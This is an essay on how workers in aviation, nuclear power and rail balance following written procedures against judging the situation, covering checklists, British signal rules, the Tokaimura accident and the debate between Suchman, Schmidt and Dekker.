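# Following procedures and judging the situation in aviation, nuclear power and rail, with lessons for AI support in less regulated trades

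## Written procedures and actual work in aviation, nuclear power and rail

Airline pilots, nuclear control room crews and train drivers do much of their work from procedures. A procedure is a written sequence of checks and actions that an organisation requires for a task or an event. Some procedures cover events that happen several times a day, such as a landing, and others cover events that a worker may never face, such as a reactor losing its coolant. The three industries put great effort into writing procedures, drilling staff in them and checking that staff follow them. They also employ researchers who study how pilots, operators and drivers work out what is going on, and what they do when a procedure does not seem to fit the situation.

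Many rules were introduced or changed after an accident. Fifty-five passengers died when a train crashed and caught fire at Meudon, near Paris, in 1842. Many could not escape because staff had locked the carriage doors after departure, and the railway then changed the rule. In *Compliance and Initiative in the Production of Safety*, Le Coze and Journé use the accident as part of their evidence that rules matter, but it also shows that a rule can be dangerous, since the old one contributed to the deaths.

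### Three procedures

The crew of a Boeing 737 sets the aircraft up for landing largely from habit, then runs a checklist of four items: engine start switches, speedbrake, landing gear and flaps. One pilot reads each item aloud, and the other looks at the lever or light and answers with its state. The checklist takes a few seconds and is meant to catch the rare flight on which someone forgot the landing gear.

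The manufacturer drafts such lists, the airline adapts them, and the regulator approves them. The US rule for airlines, *Cockpit check procedure* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the approved procedure to include every item the crew needs to check before starting engines, taking off or landing, and in engine and systems emergencies. The airline must design the procedure so that nobody has to rely on memory, and the crew "shall follow" it. Crews still memorize a few urgent first steps, such as putting on oxygen masks when the cabin loses pressure, because there is no time to find the page. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, gives guidance on writing, testing and updating procedures in *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017).

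The most immediate check on whether a pilot follows the checklist is the other pilot, whose job is to monitor. Pilots also take proficiency checks, in which they perform set manoeuvres and procedures in an aircraft or a simulator. *Appendix F to Part 121* (2010) of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the US requirements. Inspectors provide another check. In the Philippines, for example, inspections of an airline's training include checking that crews have the approved checklist and use it, according to *AC 08-014* (2023), guidance from the country's aviation authority, CAAP.

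A nuclear emergency operating procedure, the step-by-step instructions a control room crew follows after an emergency reactor shutdown, is longer and branches. At American plants with pressurised water reactors designed by Westinghouse, the crew starts with a procedure labelled E-0, for a reactor trip (a sudden shutdown) or safety injection (the pumping of emergency cooling water into the reactor system). The left column of the page lists each check with the expected response, for instance that the reactor has tripped, the control rods are at the bottom and the neutron count is falling. The right column lists what to do if the crew does not see that response, such as tripping the reactor by hand and, if that fails, going to a different procedure. The crew then confirms that the turbine has tripped and the emergency electrical supply is live, and checks whether safety injection has started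 or needs to. Depending on later checks of steam pressure, radiation and coolant pressure, the crew moves to the procedure for a broken steam line, a ruptured steam generator tube or a loss of coolant. A supervisor reads the steps aloud and the operators at the panels report what they find.

Engineers call this a symptom-based procedure. Measured plant conditions determine where the crew starts and where it goes next, so the crew doesn't have to identify the event first. The American nuclear industry rebuilt its emergency procedures this way after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The plants' owners write generic guidelines together. Each plant turns these into its own procedure, with its own equipment names and limits, and the plant's management approves it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, reviewed the guidelines and inspects the plants' procedures. It also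 licenses each operator, and operators must pass an operating test every year, largely on a simulator.

The railway example comes from Britain, where a red signal is "at danger". Trains sometimes have to pass a signal at danger, and Module S5 of the Rule Book sets out how. In the version printed in RSSB's *GERM8000 master module* (2018), a signaller could authorise this only in sixteen listed circumstances, such as when the signal was defective or a broken-down train needed assistance. The signaller first had to make sure that the line was clear, that the barriers at any controlled level crossing were shut to road traffic, and that the points (the movable rails at a junction) were set the right way. The signaller then told the driver why the train needed to pass the signal and how far it could go. The driver pressed a button to override the automatic train-stop equipment and went forward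 at caution, "even if the line appears to be clear", normally crossing any points at 15 mph or less. Even if a signal further ahead was green, the driver was not to assume that the line was clear and speed up.

A driver who passed a red signal without authority had to stop at once, tell the signaller and answer the questions on a standard form. The train then had to stay where it was until the railway's operations control agreed that it could continue, except for a short move to a better place to fill in the form.

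RSSB, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, publishes the Rule Book, which is revised every June and December, according to the *Rule Book* entry in Network Rail's glossary. Under the process described in *Management of Rule Book Change* (2017), Network Rail, which runs the track, reviews proposed changes, an RSSB committee on traffic operation validates them, and Network Rail then briefs its own staff. Another committee oversees that one. According to RSSB's *Industry Standards Coordination Committee* page, its members come from train operators, track owners, suppliers and similar groups, and the transport ministry and the rail regulator attend as observers. So the British rail industry approves its own rules while the regulator observes, whereas an American airline needs the regulator's approval for its checklist. Train companies' managers check compliance day to day by riding with drivers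 and reading the data recorders on trains.

The rule also keeps changing. Until late 2025 it contained one method for working trains through an area of planned signalling work and another for unplanned failures. RSSB's *GERT8000-S5 Iss 13* (2025) replaced both with a single method, "extended block working". Issue 13 was still current in RSSB's *GERT8000 Rule Book Module Issue History, Issue 40* (2026), which took effect in June.

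### Prescribed work and actual work

None of these documents describes what workers actually do during a shift. From the 1950s, French-speaking ergonomists, including Jean-Marie Faverge and Jacques Leplat, studied what workers did as well as what their instructions required. Eric Marsden, in his foreword to Le Coze and Journé, credits them with showing that front-line workers actively compensate for imperfect equipment, procedures and other flaws of design. Their tradition separates prescribed work, the task as the organisation specifies it, from actual work, which is what people do to get it done. For example, an operator who has to record a pressure from a sticking gauge might tap the glass, compare the reading with a neighbouring gauge and perhaps ring a colleague before writing down a number. The operator has complied with the procedure, but its one line, "record pressure", leaves out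 most of the work.

In English the pair became "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done". Marsden traces these terms to resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how organisations cope with the unexpected, and Le Coze treats them as a translation of the French. The translation changes the meaning a little, because prescribed work is written down where anybody can look it up, while imagined work is what managers, designers and rule-writers have in mind. Their idea of the work may match neither the written procedures nor what workers do on shift.

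French safety specialists distinguish two kinds of safety. *Sécurité réglée*, rule-based safety, comes from careful design and compliance with procedures, while *sécurité gérée*, managed safety, comes from the expertise of people on the spot who can handle what nobody foresaw. Any working plant or railway has some of both, and the debate is about how to combine them.

Even a detailed rule book leaves a gap between written procedures and actual work. In *Understanding safety and production risks in rail engineering planning and protection*, Wilson, Ryan and colleagues counted nearly thirty kinds of arrangement in the British rules for keeping trains away from people working on the track. Before anyone can comply, someone has to judge which arrangement suits a given night, based on the track layout, the machinery, the electrical supply, the length of the job and what is going on at neighbouring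 sites. The researchers also sat in on a meeting of senior railway people who wanted to know why engineering work often filled only half of a six-hour slot, with the rest spent moving people and equipment in and out. Pressure to use more of the slot is also part of actual work, but it isn't written into any procedure.

Written procedures are sometimes changed to fit actual work more closely. In *GERT8000-S5 Iss 9* (2020), RSSB restored an older instruction for trains that have passed a red signal without authority. If the train is blocking a junction or a level crossing, or needs to get into a platform, the instruction is to move it forward first and fill in the form afterwards. The need for this may have become clear when cars queued at a level crossing while a driver and a signaller worked through the form.

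### Working out what is happening

A person needs some explanation of what is happening to choose a procedure or to doubt one. Human factors researchers use the term "situation assessment" for building that explanation from the available signs. It is broader than diagnosis, which seeks the cause of a fault. For example, a control room crew that sees coolant pressure falling and radiation rising in a steam line might diagnose a ruptured steam generator tube, which would explain both. The crew also has to consider whether a sensor has failed, whether a colleague's action a minute ago accounts for part of the pressure drop, what the automatic systems are about to do, and whether the plant is responding as it should to the steps taken so far.

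Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied operators from the 1970s on, described three levels at which people control their actions: skills, rules and knowledge. His 1983 paper on these levels is still the usual reference.

Skill-based behaviour takes little conscious attention, as when an experienced driver brakes smoothly into a platform. In rule-based behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored "if this, then that" rule, such as calling the signaller when a signal has stayed red too long. Knowledge-based behaviour starts when no stored rule fits and the person has to reason from how the system works. The crew of United Airlines Flight 232 had to do this in 1989, when their aircraft lost all hydraulic pressure and with it the normal flight controls. They had no procedure for this, but found that they could steer roughly by varying the thrust of the two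 engines still running.

The rules in Rasmussen's "rule-based" level are in a person's head and may never have been written down, so rule-based work is not the same as following a written procedure. Someone with the procedure open may be working at any of the three levels. They may go through a familiar checklist almost without thought, or get stuck on one step and reason hard about whether a drifting needle counts as "pressure stable".

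James Reason, a British psychologist, built on these levels in his book *Human Error* (1990) and sorted failures by what the person meant to do. A slip is a correct intention carried out wrongly, as when a pilot means to raise the flaps after landing but moves the landing gear lever. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a signaller takes a phone call and forgets that a train is standing at a signal. Reason used "mistake" only for actions that go as planned when the plan itself is wrong, as when a crew isolates the healthy steam generator because it thinks that one is leaking. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rule. A track gang commits one when it starts work before its protection is complete because its time slot is running out, even though it means no harm.

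These labels depend on what the person was thinking, which investigators often have to guess. "Violation" also implies blame. The neutral word "departure" covers any difference between what the procedure requires and what the person did. A departure may turn out to be a slip, corner-cutting, or an action that saved the aircraft.

### When the step and the situation disagree

Under the 2018 British text, a driver who was stopped at a red signal and could not reach the signaller by any means could pass one type of signal, an intermediate block home signal, on the driver's own authority. This type of signal divides a long stretch of line between signal boxes. The driver had to proceed with caution throughout, go no faster than 10 mph in tunnels, and stop at the next signal to try the signaller again, even if that signal was green. RSSB withdrew the permission in December 2020. Its summary of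 the change gives no reason, but a likely one is that digital train radio had left few places where a driver could not reach anyone. Under Sydney Trains' *NSG 608 Passing signals at STOP* (2022), drivers need authority to pass signals classed as absolute, but may pass those classed as permissive if they consider it safe.

The American rules for the other two industries contain a broader exception. In an emergency that calls for immediate decision and action, an airline captain may depart from prescribed procedures as far as safety requires. Nuclear plant staff may depart from the plant's licence conditions when they must act at once to protect the public and no adequate action within those conditions is immediately apparent, provided that a licensed senior operator approves first. These rules establish who may depart from procedures, but they are much less help to a captain or shift supervisor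 who has to decide, with alarms sounding, whether the situation qualifies. The procedure may be wrong for the event, but it may equally be right if the person has misread the event or an instrument is faulty.

Daniellou, Boissières and Simard (2011) argue in *Human and organizational factors of safety* that accident rates have reached a plateau at many companies in hazardous industries, and that strengthening formal procedures no longer reduces failures there. They draw the plateau as a sketched curve without figures, so it is better read as the judgement of people with long experience of these industries than as a measurement. They also ask how much written regulation operators can handle and whether operators understand the reasons for it.

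Specialists differ on what a person should do when a written step doesn't seem to fit the situation, and on how the organisation should prepare for this. Advocates of close adherence want the person to follow the step, or stop and get authority to depart from it, because they think a procedure contains more thought than anyone can manage under pressure. Researchers who start from situated action, a term popularised by the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, reply that people always work out what to do from the circumstances, using plans and procedures as one input, and that organisations should train and equip them to do so. Others recommend exact steps where the organisation can predict the work, and goals or guidance where it cannot. Practitioners of human reliability analysis identify the ways people can fail at a task and estimate the probability of each, so that the organisation can see where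 a better procedure, more training or a design change would reduce risk most.

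## The case for close adherence to procedures

Advocates of close adherence accept that procedures contain mistakes, but they argue that when a step looks wrong to the person carrying it out, that person has probably missed something. Figures on how often departures from procedure end in harm are relevant to this claim, but most of the argument concerns how written procedures help the people who use them.

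### Analysis and memory

When an engine stops, the crew has to respond within a few minutes, using the gauges in front of it. The manufacturer's engineers have months to work out the response in advance, with design data and test flights to draw on and time to debate the order of the steps. Symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants likewise give operators responses that engineers have worked out beforehand.

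*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes an emergency in which following the checklist worked. In 1983 both engines of a Republic Airlines DC-9-82 stopped at 35,000 feet over Utah. On the way down the crew carried out the emergency checklist and switched on all the fuel pumps, and both engines restarted at 12,200 feet. Investigators found that the main tanks in the wings were empty, while the centre tank held enough fuel to finish the flight. The crew could restore the fuel supply without first working out why it had failed.

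It had failed because of a slip with the ordinary climb checklist. A knob had come off the autopilot during takeoff, and the captain, distracted, called for the checklist earlier than usual. The first officer was working through it alone when the captain told him to retract the flaps and a controller told him to change radio frequency. The first officer wrote afterwards that he might have left the centre tank's pumps off.

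The usual argument for writing steps down is that people forget them. Gross, in an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, lists distraction, fatigue, overload and complacency as reasons why crews miss steps, and points out that a written list retains every item. But a pilot using a paper card can still forget where he stopped, because the card has no marker. Some airlines tell pilots to announce a "hold" when something interrupts them, but most of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said they very rarely did so.

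Someone also has to remember to start a checklist. Northwest Airlines crews at Detroit usually finished their taxi checklist within a minute or two of moving off. In 1987 the crew of Flight 255 had to deal with new weather information and check runway data first. By then, the aircraft had passed the part of the airport where crews normally ran the checklist. They took off without extending the flaps and slats, and crashed.

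The analysis built into procedures also has a limit. In *Aeronautical Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian drew on pilot interviews, simulator observations and the checklists themselves, and found that designers' expectations about how crews would use emergency checklists often did not match real emergencies. An advocate of adherence would take this as a reason to write better checklists. That is fair, but crews still have to use the existing checklists until better ones replace them.

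### Two pilots and a checklist

Airline crews usually run a checklist using a method called challenge and response. Degani and Wiener prefer "challenge-verification-response", because much of the method's value comes from the verification step. As with the 737's landing checklist, the pilots set up the aircraft from memory before one of them reads out the items. When the reader calls "flaps", both pilots look at the flap lever or indicator before the second pilot calls out the setting. The reader then announces when the checklist is complete, so that both pilots can turn to other tasks.

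The method provides two separate checks. Pilots use the card to catch what they forgot when they set up the aircraft, and each pilot catches what the other misreads. Under the main alternative, the "do-list", a pilot sets each item only when a colleague reads it out. If an interruption makes them skip a line, that item will not already have been set.

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews from the cockpit at one American airline, on 72 flights totaling about 140 hours, without telling them the specific purpose of the observations. Some pilots touched the checklist card but recited the items from memory, or took it out at night and left the light off. Others read the items aloud without looking up, so only one pilot was checking. In busy phases such as the approach, the pilot at the controls often gave the correct answer before looking at the item. Several crews called a few items together and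 answered them together, a habit that other researchers had already found among nuclear plant operators. Many pilots mumbled the call that the checklist was complete or left it out.

Each shortcut removes a specific check. A pilot who answers "flaps, fifteen" out of habit will give the same answer when the flaps are up. But Degani and Wiener did not count how often crews took each shortcut, or how many errors the full method catches, so their study explains how the checks protect against error but not how much they help. A sceptic could add that these were working crews on ordinary flights, and that pilots evidently manage without the full method most of the time.

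Shared procedures also let colleagues predict each other. One pilot described losing this predictability after his airline was taken over. At his old airline, first officers extended the flaps without being told, once the ground agent had saluted the aircraft away. The new owner wanted them to wait for the captain's command. It also forbade crews to complete the taxi checklist, which covered the flaps, while taxiing on one engine. In a long queue the pilot shut down an engine to save fuel, and the checklist stayed unfinished. He discovered the omission on the runway, when he advanced the power and a recorded voice called "flaps/slats".

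### Railway staff who cannot see one another

Two pilots can look at the same lever, but railway workers who depend on each other may be miles apart. When engineers need to work on a line, British railways close it to normal traffic, an arrangement called a possession. The signaller may be in a distant control centre, and the track workers may be round a curve, so that the line ahead looks empty to the driver of the engineering train.

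Different signallers may control two routes into a section of line closed for engineering work. If the person in charge of the possession speaks to only one of them, the other may send a train towards the workers. Issue 12 of RSSB's *Possession of a running line for engineering work* closed this gap with a revised rule requiring the person in charge to contact and make the arrangements with every signaller who controls a protecting signal. It also added a rule that staff must tell the drivers of engineering trains already standing on the line that the possession has been granted before authorising them to move.

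Paperwork helps everyone work from the same information. On Transport for London's (2022) line blockage form, the signaller and the people arranging the work record where the blocked line begins and ends, which signal or marker protects it, and how it is protected. In the British driver's manual published by RSSB (2015), green text in the margin shows who must carry out each rule.

A rule cannot coordinate two parties if only one of them knows it. According to the summary of changes in RSSB's *GERT8000-T3 Iss 13* (2025), handbooks for the staff in charge of possessions contained an instruction that was missing from the drivers' rules, so drivers had no way of knowing about it. RSSB added the matching instruction, which came into force in December 2025.

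The case for adherence is strongest when people cannot see the hazard a procedure guards against. An experienced train driver may judge speed and braking distance better than any rule-writer, but cannot know from experience that a gang is working on the track beyond the curve. A driver who moves early because the track looks clear also gives the signaller a false picture of the line, and the signaller may then make a sound decision based on wrong information.

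### The Tokaimura accident

On 30 September 1999 three workers at a uranium processing plant in the Japanese village of Tokai set off a nuclear chain reaction in a steel tank. It continued for about twenty hours, and two of the workers later died from the radiation. Advocates of close adherence can cite the accident as a very clear example of a constraint that people on the spot cannot see.

The plant belonged to JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining. The workers were dissolving uranium powder in nitric acid to make a solution for Joyo, an experimental reactor. Uranium-235, the form that splits most readily, made up 18.8% of this uranium by mass, compared with the plant's usual 3 to 5%. When a uranium-235 atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If enough neutrons escape from the vessel, the reaction dies out. A tall, narrow column lets more neutrons escape through its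 sides than a wide tank does, so the same solution can be safe in the column but sustain a chain reaction, or "go critical", in the tank.

Under the government-approved process, workers dissolved the powder in a special tank, in batches of no more than 2.4 kg of uranium, and piped the solution into narrow columns. JCO had changed this over the years. Workers began dissolving the powder in ten-litre steel buckets. The Los Angeles Times' *Shortcomings Surface at Nuclear Site* reports that this took half an hour, compared with three hours for the proper method. They also mixed several batches together in the columns. In 1999 they bypassed the columns as well and poured the solution through a funnel into a precipitation tank, a wide vessel meant to hold one batch at a time during another stage of the process. The tank had a stirrer and was easier to empty than the columns, whose tap was only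 about ten centimetres above the floor.

The workers poured in four batches on 29 September and three more the next morning. The sixth batch would have looked the same as the first, but the radiation alarms sounded during the seventh. By then the tank held about 16.6 kg of uranium, nearly seven times its limit.

*An Analysis of Tokaimura Nuclear Criticality Accident*, by Tsuchiya, Tanabe and colleagues, lists several reasons the workers had to think that this was safe. In 1995 and 1996 staff had put as much as 16 kg into a column without incident, so the workers assumed that the tank could take the same amount. They also asked an expert in the management whether they could mix the solution in the tank. He said it was safe, apparently thinking that they meant the plant's usual, less enriched uranium. They were also in some hurry, because new crew members were due in October and the workers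 wanted to train them from the first stage of the process.

Nobody had taught the three workers about criticality. Two had never run this process, and the third had a few months' experience of it. The NRC (2000), the American nuclear regulator, concluded in its review that the accident would in all likelihood not have happened had they known that certain actions could start a chain reaction. In Richardson's *U.S. DOE Trip Report of Visit to Tokyo and Toki-Mura, Japan* (2000), the experts whom the US energy secretary sent to Japan similarly wanted people who handle such material to follow the controls rigorously and to understand why they matter. Someone who has never heard of criticality cannot see the reason for a 2.4 kg limit and may regard it as merely inconvenient.

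### What management had accepted

JCO's president blamed a failure to follow the rules, as The Japan Times reported in *Tokai disaster no closer to resolution* (2000). It is not clear which rules he meant, because JCO had written the use of buckets into its own manual without the government's approval. A worker who followed the manual exactly was therefore breaching the company's licence. Company spokesmen told the media that they had not submitted the new procedure because they knew the regulator would refuse it.

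Tsuchiya and colleagues trace the changes to *kaizen*, the Japanese practice of continual small improvements by everyone involved. Workers at JCO would change a procedure, and the company would often revise the manual afterwards. The company was also under financial pressure. Its sales fell from 3.25 billion yen in 1991 to 1.72 billion in 1998, and it cut its technical staff from 34 to 20. The safety control manager was also the quality control manager.

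Accounts conflict on who at JCO approved the changes. According to the NRC, the manufacturing and quality assurance divisions approved the second procedure without the safety division. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, reports that JCO's safety group approved the first two changes. The Nuclear Safety Commission's *A Summary of the Report of the Criticality Accident Investigation Committee* (1999), from the official Japanese inquiry, is closer to the NRC's account and criticises the company for not requiring approval from the head of safety management or the chief fuel technician. It is less clear whether senior managers knew about the precipitation tank. Police reportedly found that they were unaware of the illegal procedures, and the NRC left the question open.

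The regulator also contributed to the accident. It had licensed the plant on the assumption that a criticality accident was impossible there, and had not inspected it since 1992. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, published by a campaign group, also blames the customer, a state nuclear corporation. The customer wanted the solution in uniform lots of 40 litres, which needed only one quality test each, but each lot contained several times the uranium allowed in a batch. JCO first made these lots by blending the liquid across many small cans, then used the columns, and finally the tank. The safety review had examined none of these methods. The campaign group is partisan, but the official inquiry also judged the process for making 40-litre lots inappropriate.

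In 2003 a court gave suspended prison sentences to the former plant head and five other managers and supervisors over the JCO criticality accident, and fined the company one million yen. Furuta, Sasou and Kubota (2000), in *Human Factor Analysis of JCO Criticality Accident*, call the accident a typical organisational one, though the workers set it off by departing from the approved procedure.

This history weakens the simple version of the adherence argument, in which careless workers ignore a sound rule, more than it weakens a careful version. Even JCO's unauthorised manual specified the narrow columns for the solution, so workers who had followed it would very probably have been unharmed. The workers did stop and ask an expert before they used the tank, much as advocates of adherence recommend, but they asked informally, and he gave the wrong answer because he had a different uranium in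 mind. A formal review of the change would have required a written record of the enrichment, the quantity and the vessel, and he might have noticed the difference there. On this view, managers need to follow procedures as closely as workers do, especially when they change them.

### Rules that accumulate

One objection to close adherence is that each accident produces more rules until nobody can follow them all. In *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, Mascini (2005) describes how politicians call for tighter enforcement when an inquiry finds that someone broke a rule. They assume that the rule was good and that people could have complied with it. Mascini thinks hindsight makes this assumption too easy, so he studied a Dutch coke factory and judged violations by the risks and reasons at the time. Staff followed most rules without hesitation and rated the importance of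 healthy and safe production 4.6 out of 5, but they regularly broke some rules. One mechanic had moved his fire extinguishers to another oven when he found that he still had two bolts to grind at the first. He did not want to drag the extinguishers back, so he left them there. A rule already covered this situation, so it is hard to see how adding another would have helped.

Airline checklists have grown in a similar way. Degani and Wiener found one airline whose DC-9 crews had to check 81 items between engine start and takeoff. Crews on short routes may run their checklists up to ten times a day, and pilots at this airline worried about poor checklist discipline. One airline flying the Boeing 757 required 50 checks before takeoff, while another required 13. According to Degani and Wiener, company lawyers always want to include an item when there is doubt about whether it belongs on the checklist.

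Advocates reply that badly written rules are no reason to disregard good ones, and that organisations should remove unnecessary rules. The American airlines' trade association recommended in 1986 that normal checklists contain only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operations. Some rules also add little to a worker's load. The requirement that ships carry enough lifeboats for everyone aboard, for example, gives an officer on watch almost nothing extra to remember. Le Coze and Journé recall that it was introduced after the *Titanic* sank with lifeboats for only half the people aboard.

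The reply is sound but incomplete, because the incentives favour keeping items in. Nobody can easily show that a shorter checklist prevented an accident, and after a crash, as Degani and Wiener observe, an airline would struggle to defend having left an item out. Pruning does happen, as when RSSB merged its two methods for working trains through signalling work and failures, but it needs someone with the authority to delete a rule and take the blame if something later goes wrong.

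### Working to rule

Another objection comes from work-to-rule protests, in which staff do exactly what the rules require and no more. In the summer of 1968 PATCO, a new union of American air traffic controllers, began a campaign called Operation Air Safety, telling its members to keep strictly to the official minimum distances between aircraft. Long delays followed. If full compliance can bring traffic close to a standstill, then the system normally depends on people who do not fully comply, and an employer who demands strict adherence could not run its usual service if staff obeyed.

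Part of the answer is that these disputes exaggerate the disruption compliance causes. Workers can choose the slowest reading of every vague rule, and they often withdraw other cooperation. When British rail unions worked to rule in 1972, they also banned overtime, so the cancelled trains are not a measure of how much disruption the rules alone would have caused. This answer is weaker for the controllers, because a numerical minimum distance leaves little room for a slow reading.

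A better answer is that the delays exposed a conflict between the timetable and the safety standard. Somebody should resolve it openly, either by reducing traffic or by changing the standard after proper analysis, so that individual controllers don't have to reduce the distances between aircraft and take the blame for a collision. In 1969 the FAA capped hourly flights at five of the country's busiest airports.

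## The case for treating procedures as one resource among others

Capping flights can bring a timetable into line with the rules, but the rules still won't cover everything a controller meets during a shift. Researchers who start from the idea of situated action think that no rewriting of the rules could make them cover everything. Much of their argument goes back to a case of missing paperwork in an accounting office.

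### The missing page and the photocopier

In the summer of 1979, Lucy Suchman recorded conversations in the accounting office of a large corporation. The office had a seven-step procedure for paying suppliers. Staff matched each invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received, checked the prices and tax, paid, and filed the papers together. Her paper *Office Procedure as Practical Action* follows a clerk and her supervisor through a case in which the papers did not match.

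A supplier had sent an overdue bill for the last two items in an order of eight. The purchase order was missing. The receiving department had ticked off all eight items, but the files showed payment for only two, so the office seemed to owe money for four more items that the supplier had not asked it to pay for. Then a clerk noticed that an invoice in the paid file was missing page one. The tax on page two was too high for the goods listed there, so page one must have listed the four items, and the office had already paid for them. Her supervisor told her to ring the supplier, promise payment of the overdue bill and ask for the missing page.

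Once the page arrived, the file would look as if staff had followed the steps in order. Suchman does not think they were faking anything. They used the procedure to know what a complete record should contain, and worked out for themselves how to produce one.

Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, extended the argument with films of people using a large Xerox photocopier for the first time, often in pairs. A computer attached to the copier displayed instructions one screen at a time, moving to the next when sensors registered a change in the machine, such as a closed cover.

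One pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could make these only from loose sheets, so they first had to make a loose master copy. They did, but the two-sided copies came out with the pages in the wrong order, and they started again. The screen now showed the instructions for copying a bound document, which they had already done. They waited, and one of them expected the machine to carry on "after it realizes that we've done all that", but the computer kept no record of the earlier attempt. They opened and closed part of the copier to try to move it along, and only later thought of changing their answer to the question of whether the document was bound.

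The instructions on the screen were correct for someone starting from a bound journal. The difficulty was recognising that this description no longer fitted. Suchman argues that an instruction's writer cannot remove this difficulty, because readers must always connect the words to their own circumstances, and any extra words need interpreting too. Another user took "all of your originals" to mean one page at a time, and the machine accepted the first page of her three-page document as the whole. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can leave out most detail because the traveller can also see the ground.

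Unlike an airline pilot, who has run the landing checklist many hundreds of times, these people had never touched the copier. Suchman chose beginners because skilled users interpret instructions so smoothly that an observer can't see them doing it. That is plausible, but it means her films cannot show how much interpreting a skilled user still has to do. More than twenty years later, in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman stood by the argument but described the copier study as an "uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" rather than a study of people using such machines in their ordinary work.

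### Maps and scripts

Schmidt (1999), in *Of maps and scripts*, agrees that no text can describe an action completely, but objects to the evidence. The accounting case was a recovery from a breakdown, and the designers of the payment procedure had presumably not meant it for files with missing pages. Suchman's data do not cover how the clerk dealt with ordinary invoices, and it would be odd if every one of them had needed investigation.

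Schmidt thinks that some written constructs, including the airline checklist, work as scripts that give people their next step. His main example is a manufacturer, Repro Equipment, that used *kanban* cards to coordinate its workshops. Each container of parts carried a card with the part number and the batch size. When a worker further down the line had used the parts, the card went back to the person who made them as an order for another batch. Nobody could make a part without a card. A worker who received one made the batch without asking whether the factory needed it, and could not easily have found out, because that depended on orders and stocks all over the plant.

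The system coped badly with swings in demand. If somebody used up a part that went into only one rare model, its card would trigger a new batch that the factory might not need for months. A forklift driver who had heard about a rush order might therefore keep that card in his back pocket for a while. When the managers found out, they were delighted, and the chief executive said that without these workers "we'd have gone bust a long time ago". Schmidt points out that the driver had adjusted the system for one case without abandoning it, and that it went back to normal when he returned the card.

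People also write scripts for themselves when talking is no longer enough. Schmidt describes eleven programmers at a Danish company, Foss Electric, who had worked alone or in pairs. On a joint project, they lost track of each other's work so badly that they almost gave up on their goals for the software. They recovered partly by inventing a form for reporting faults and rules for passing it on. Railway staff who work miles apart need written rules for much the same reason.

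The reply limits Suchman's claim. She wrote that plans do not "in any strong sense" determine the course of action, but on an ordinary day the cards did determine what workers made next, and the workers were right to follow them. According to Schmidt, a text can serve as a script to the extent that its writers could work out in advance how the tasks depend on one another. The same text may serve as a script in normal conditions but only as a map after something has gone wrong.

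Her more modest claim survives, and it is the one that matters for safety. The driver could not have learned about the rush order from the card. A script is reliable only under certain conditions, and somebody has to notice when they no longer hold. Researchers also found this when they watched nuclear crews follow emergency procedures in a simulator. Suchman's later chapter *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices* recommends studying how people make, use and dispute particular plans, which is close to what Schmidt had asked for.

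### Dekker's double bind

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) draws on Suchman to advise organisations on safety, contrasting two models of procedures. In the first, a procedure is the best thought-out and therefore safest way to do a job. Following it mostly means applying if-then rules, and an organisation becomes safer by teaching people the procedures and making sure they comply. In the second, procedures are resources for action. A procedure cannot specify how to apply it in every situation, so safety depends on people who can judge when and how to adapt it. Dekker observes that engineers could automate a before-landing checklist, but nobody has fully done so because approaches differ in timing and workload and pilots have to fit the checks in.

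The second model is not a recommendation to improvise. Workers may come to harm if they keep to a procedure that no longer fits the situation, or if they adapt it without knowing enough. Others will then blame them for being inflexible in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Dekker calls this a double bind. The workers at Tokaimura made an adaptation that failed.

He argues that stricter enforcement does not remove the dilemma. Turning down a smoke alarm's sensitivity gives fewer false alarms but more missed fires. Similarly, a manager who punishes departures from procedure makes staff wait for stronger evidence before they depart, which prevents some bad improvisations but delays some necessary ones. Relaxing the rules has the opposite effect. To reduce both kinds of failure, people have to get better at telling when to follow a procedure and when to depart from it.

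Dekker therefore wants organisations to find out why practice differs from procedure and to train people in adapting. He concedes that how to train them "remains elusive". His one worked example comes from an airline researcher who noticed that overloaded pilots drop some tasks before others, and proposed that airlines decide in advance which tasks to drop first and train crews accordingly. A preset order for dropping tasks is more or less another procedure, though it sounds sensible.

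He also recognises how adaptation goes wrong over time. When a small departure from the rule succeeds, it can become the new normal, and the next departure is again only a small step. JCO's move from buckets to columns to the precipitation tank fits this description closely.

### Four arguments against the first model

Dekker gives four reasons for thinking that the first model is inadequate, and they are not equally good.

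The first concerns accident statistics. A study for an aircraft manufacturer named pilots' deviation from basic procedures as a primary factor in almost a hundred accidents. Dekker replies that investigators who look only at accidents cannot learn much from finding deviations there, since safe flights may contain just as many. The logic is sound, because if crews deviate from procedure on half of all flights, finding deviations in half of all accidents would not show that they are dangerous. But this removes evidence against deviations without supplying any in their favour. Only a count can show whether safe flights contain as many, and some deviations may be far more dangerous than others.

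His second argument is that real work involves scarce time, missing tools and conflicting goals. He cites work-to-rule disputes but relies more on aircraft maintenance. A mechanic may have half an hour to get an aircraft ready for its next flight when it has several faults and is parked far from the right parts. Supervisors take the mechanic's signature to mean that somebody followed the procedure, while the mechanic takes it to mean that the job got done despite these obstacles, often with the help of unofficial notes that mechanics make for themselves.

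This is a convincing description of maintenance, and it explains why telling mechanics to comply achieves so little. It does not show that their methods are safe. In 1990 a British Airways maintenance manager, working at night, replaced the bolts in a cockpit windscreen and chose the new ones by comparing them by eye with the old. Most were slightly too narrow. The windscreen blew out on the next flight and the captain was sucked halfway through the opening, though he survived. The manager was the sort of person Dekker has in mind, experienced and trying to get the aircraft ready on time.

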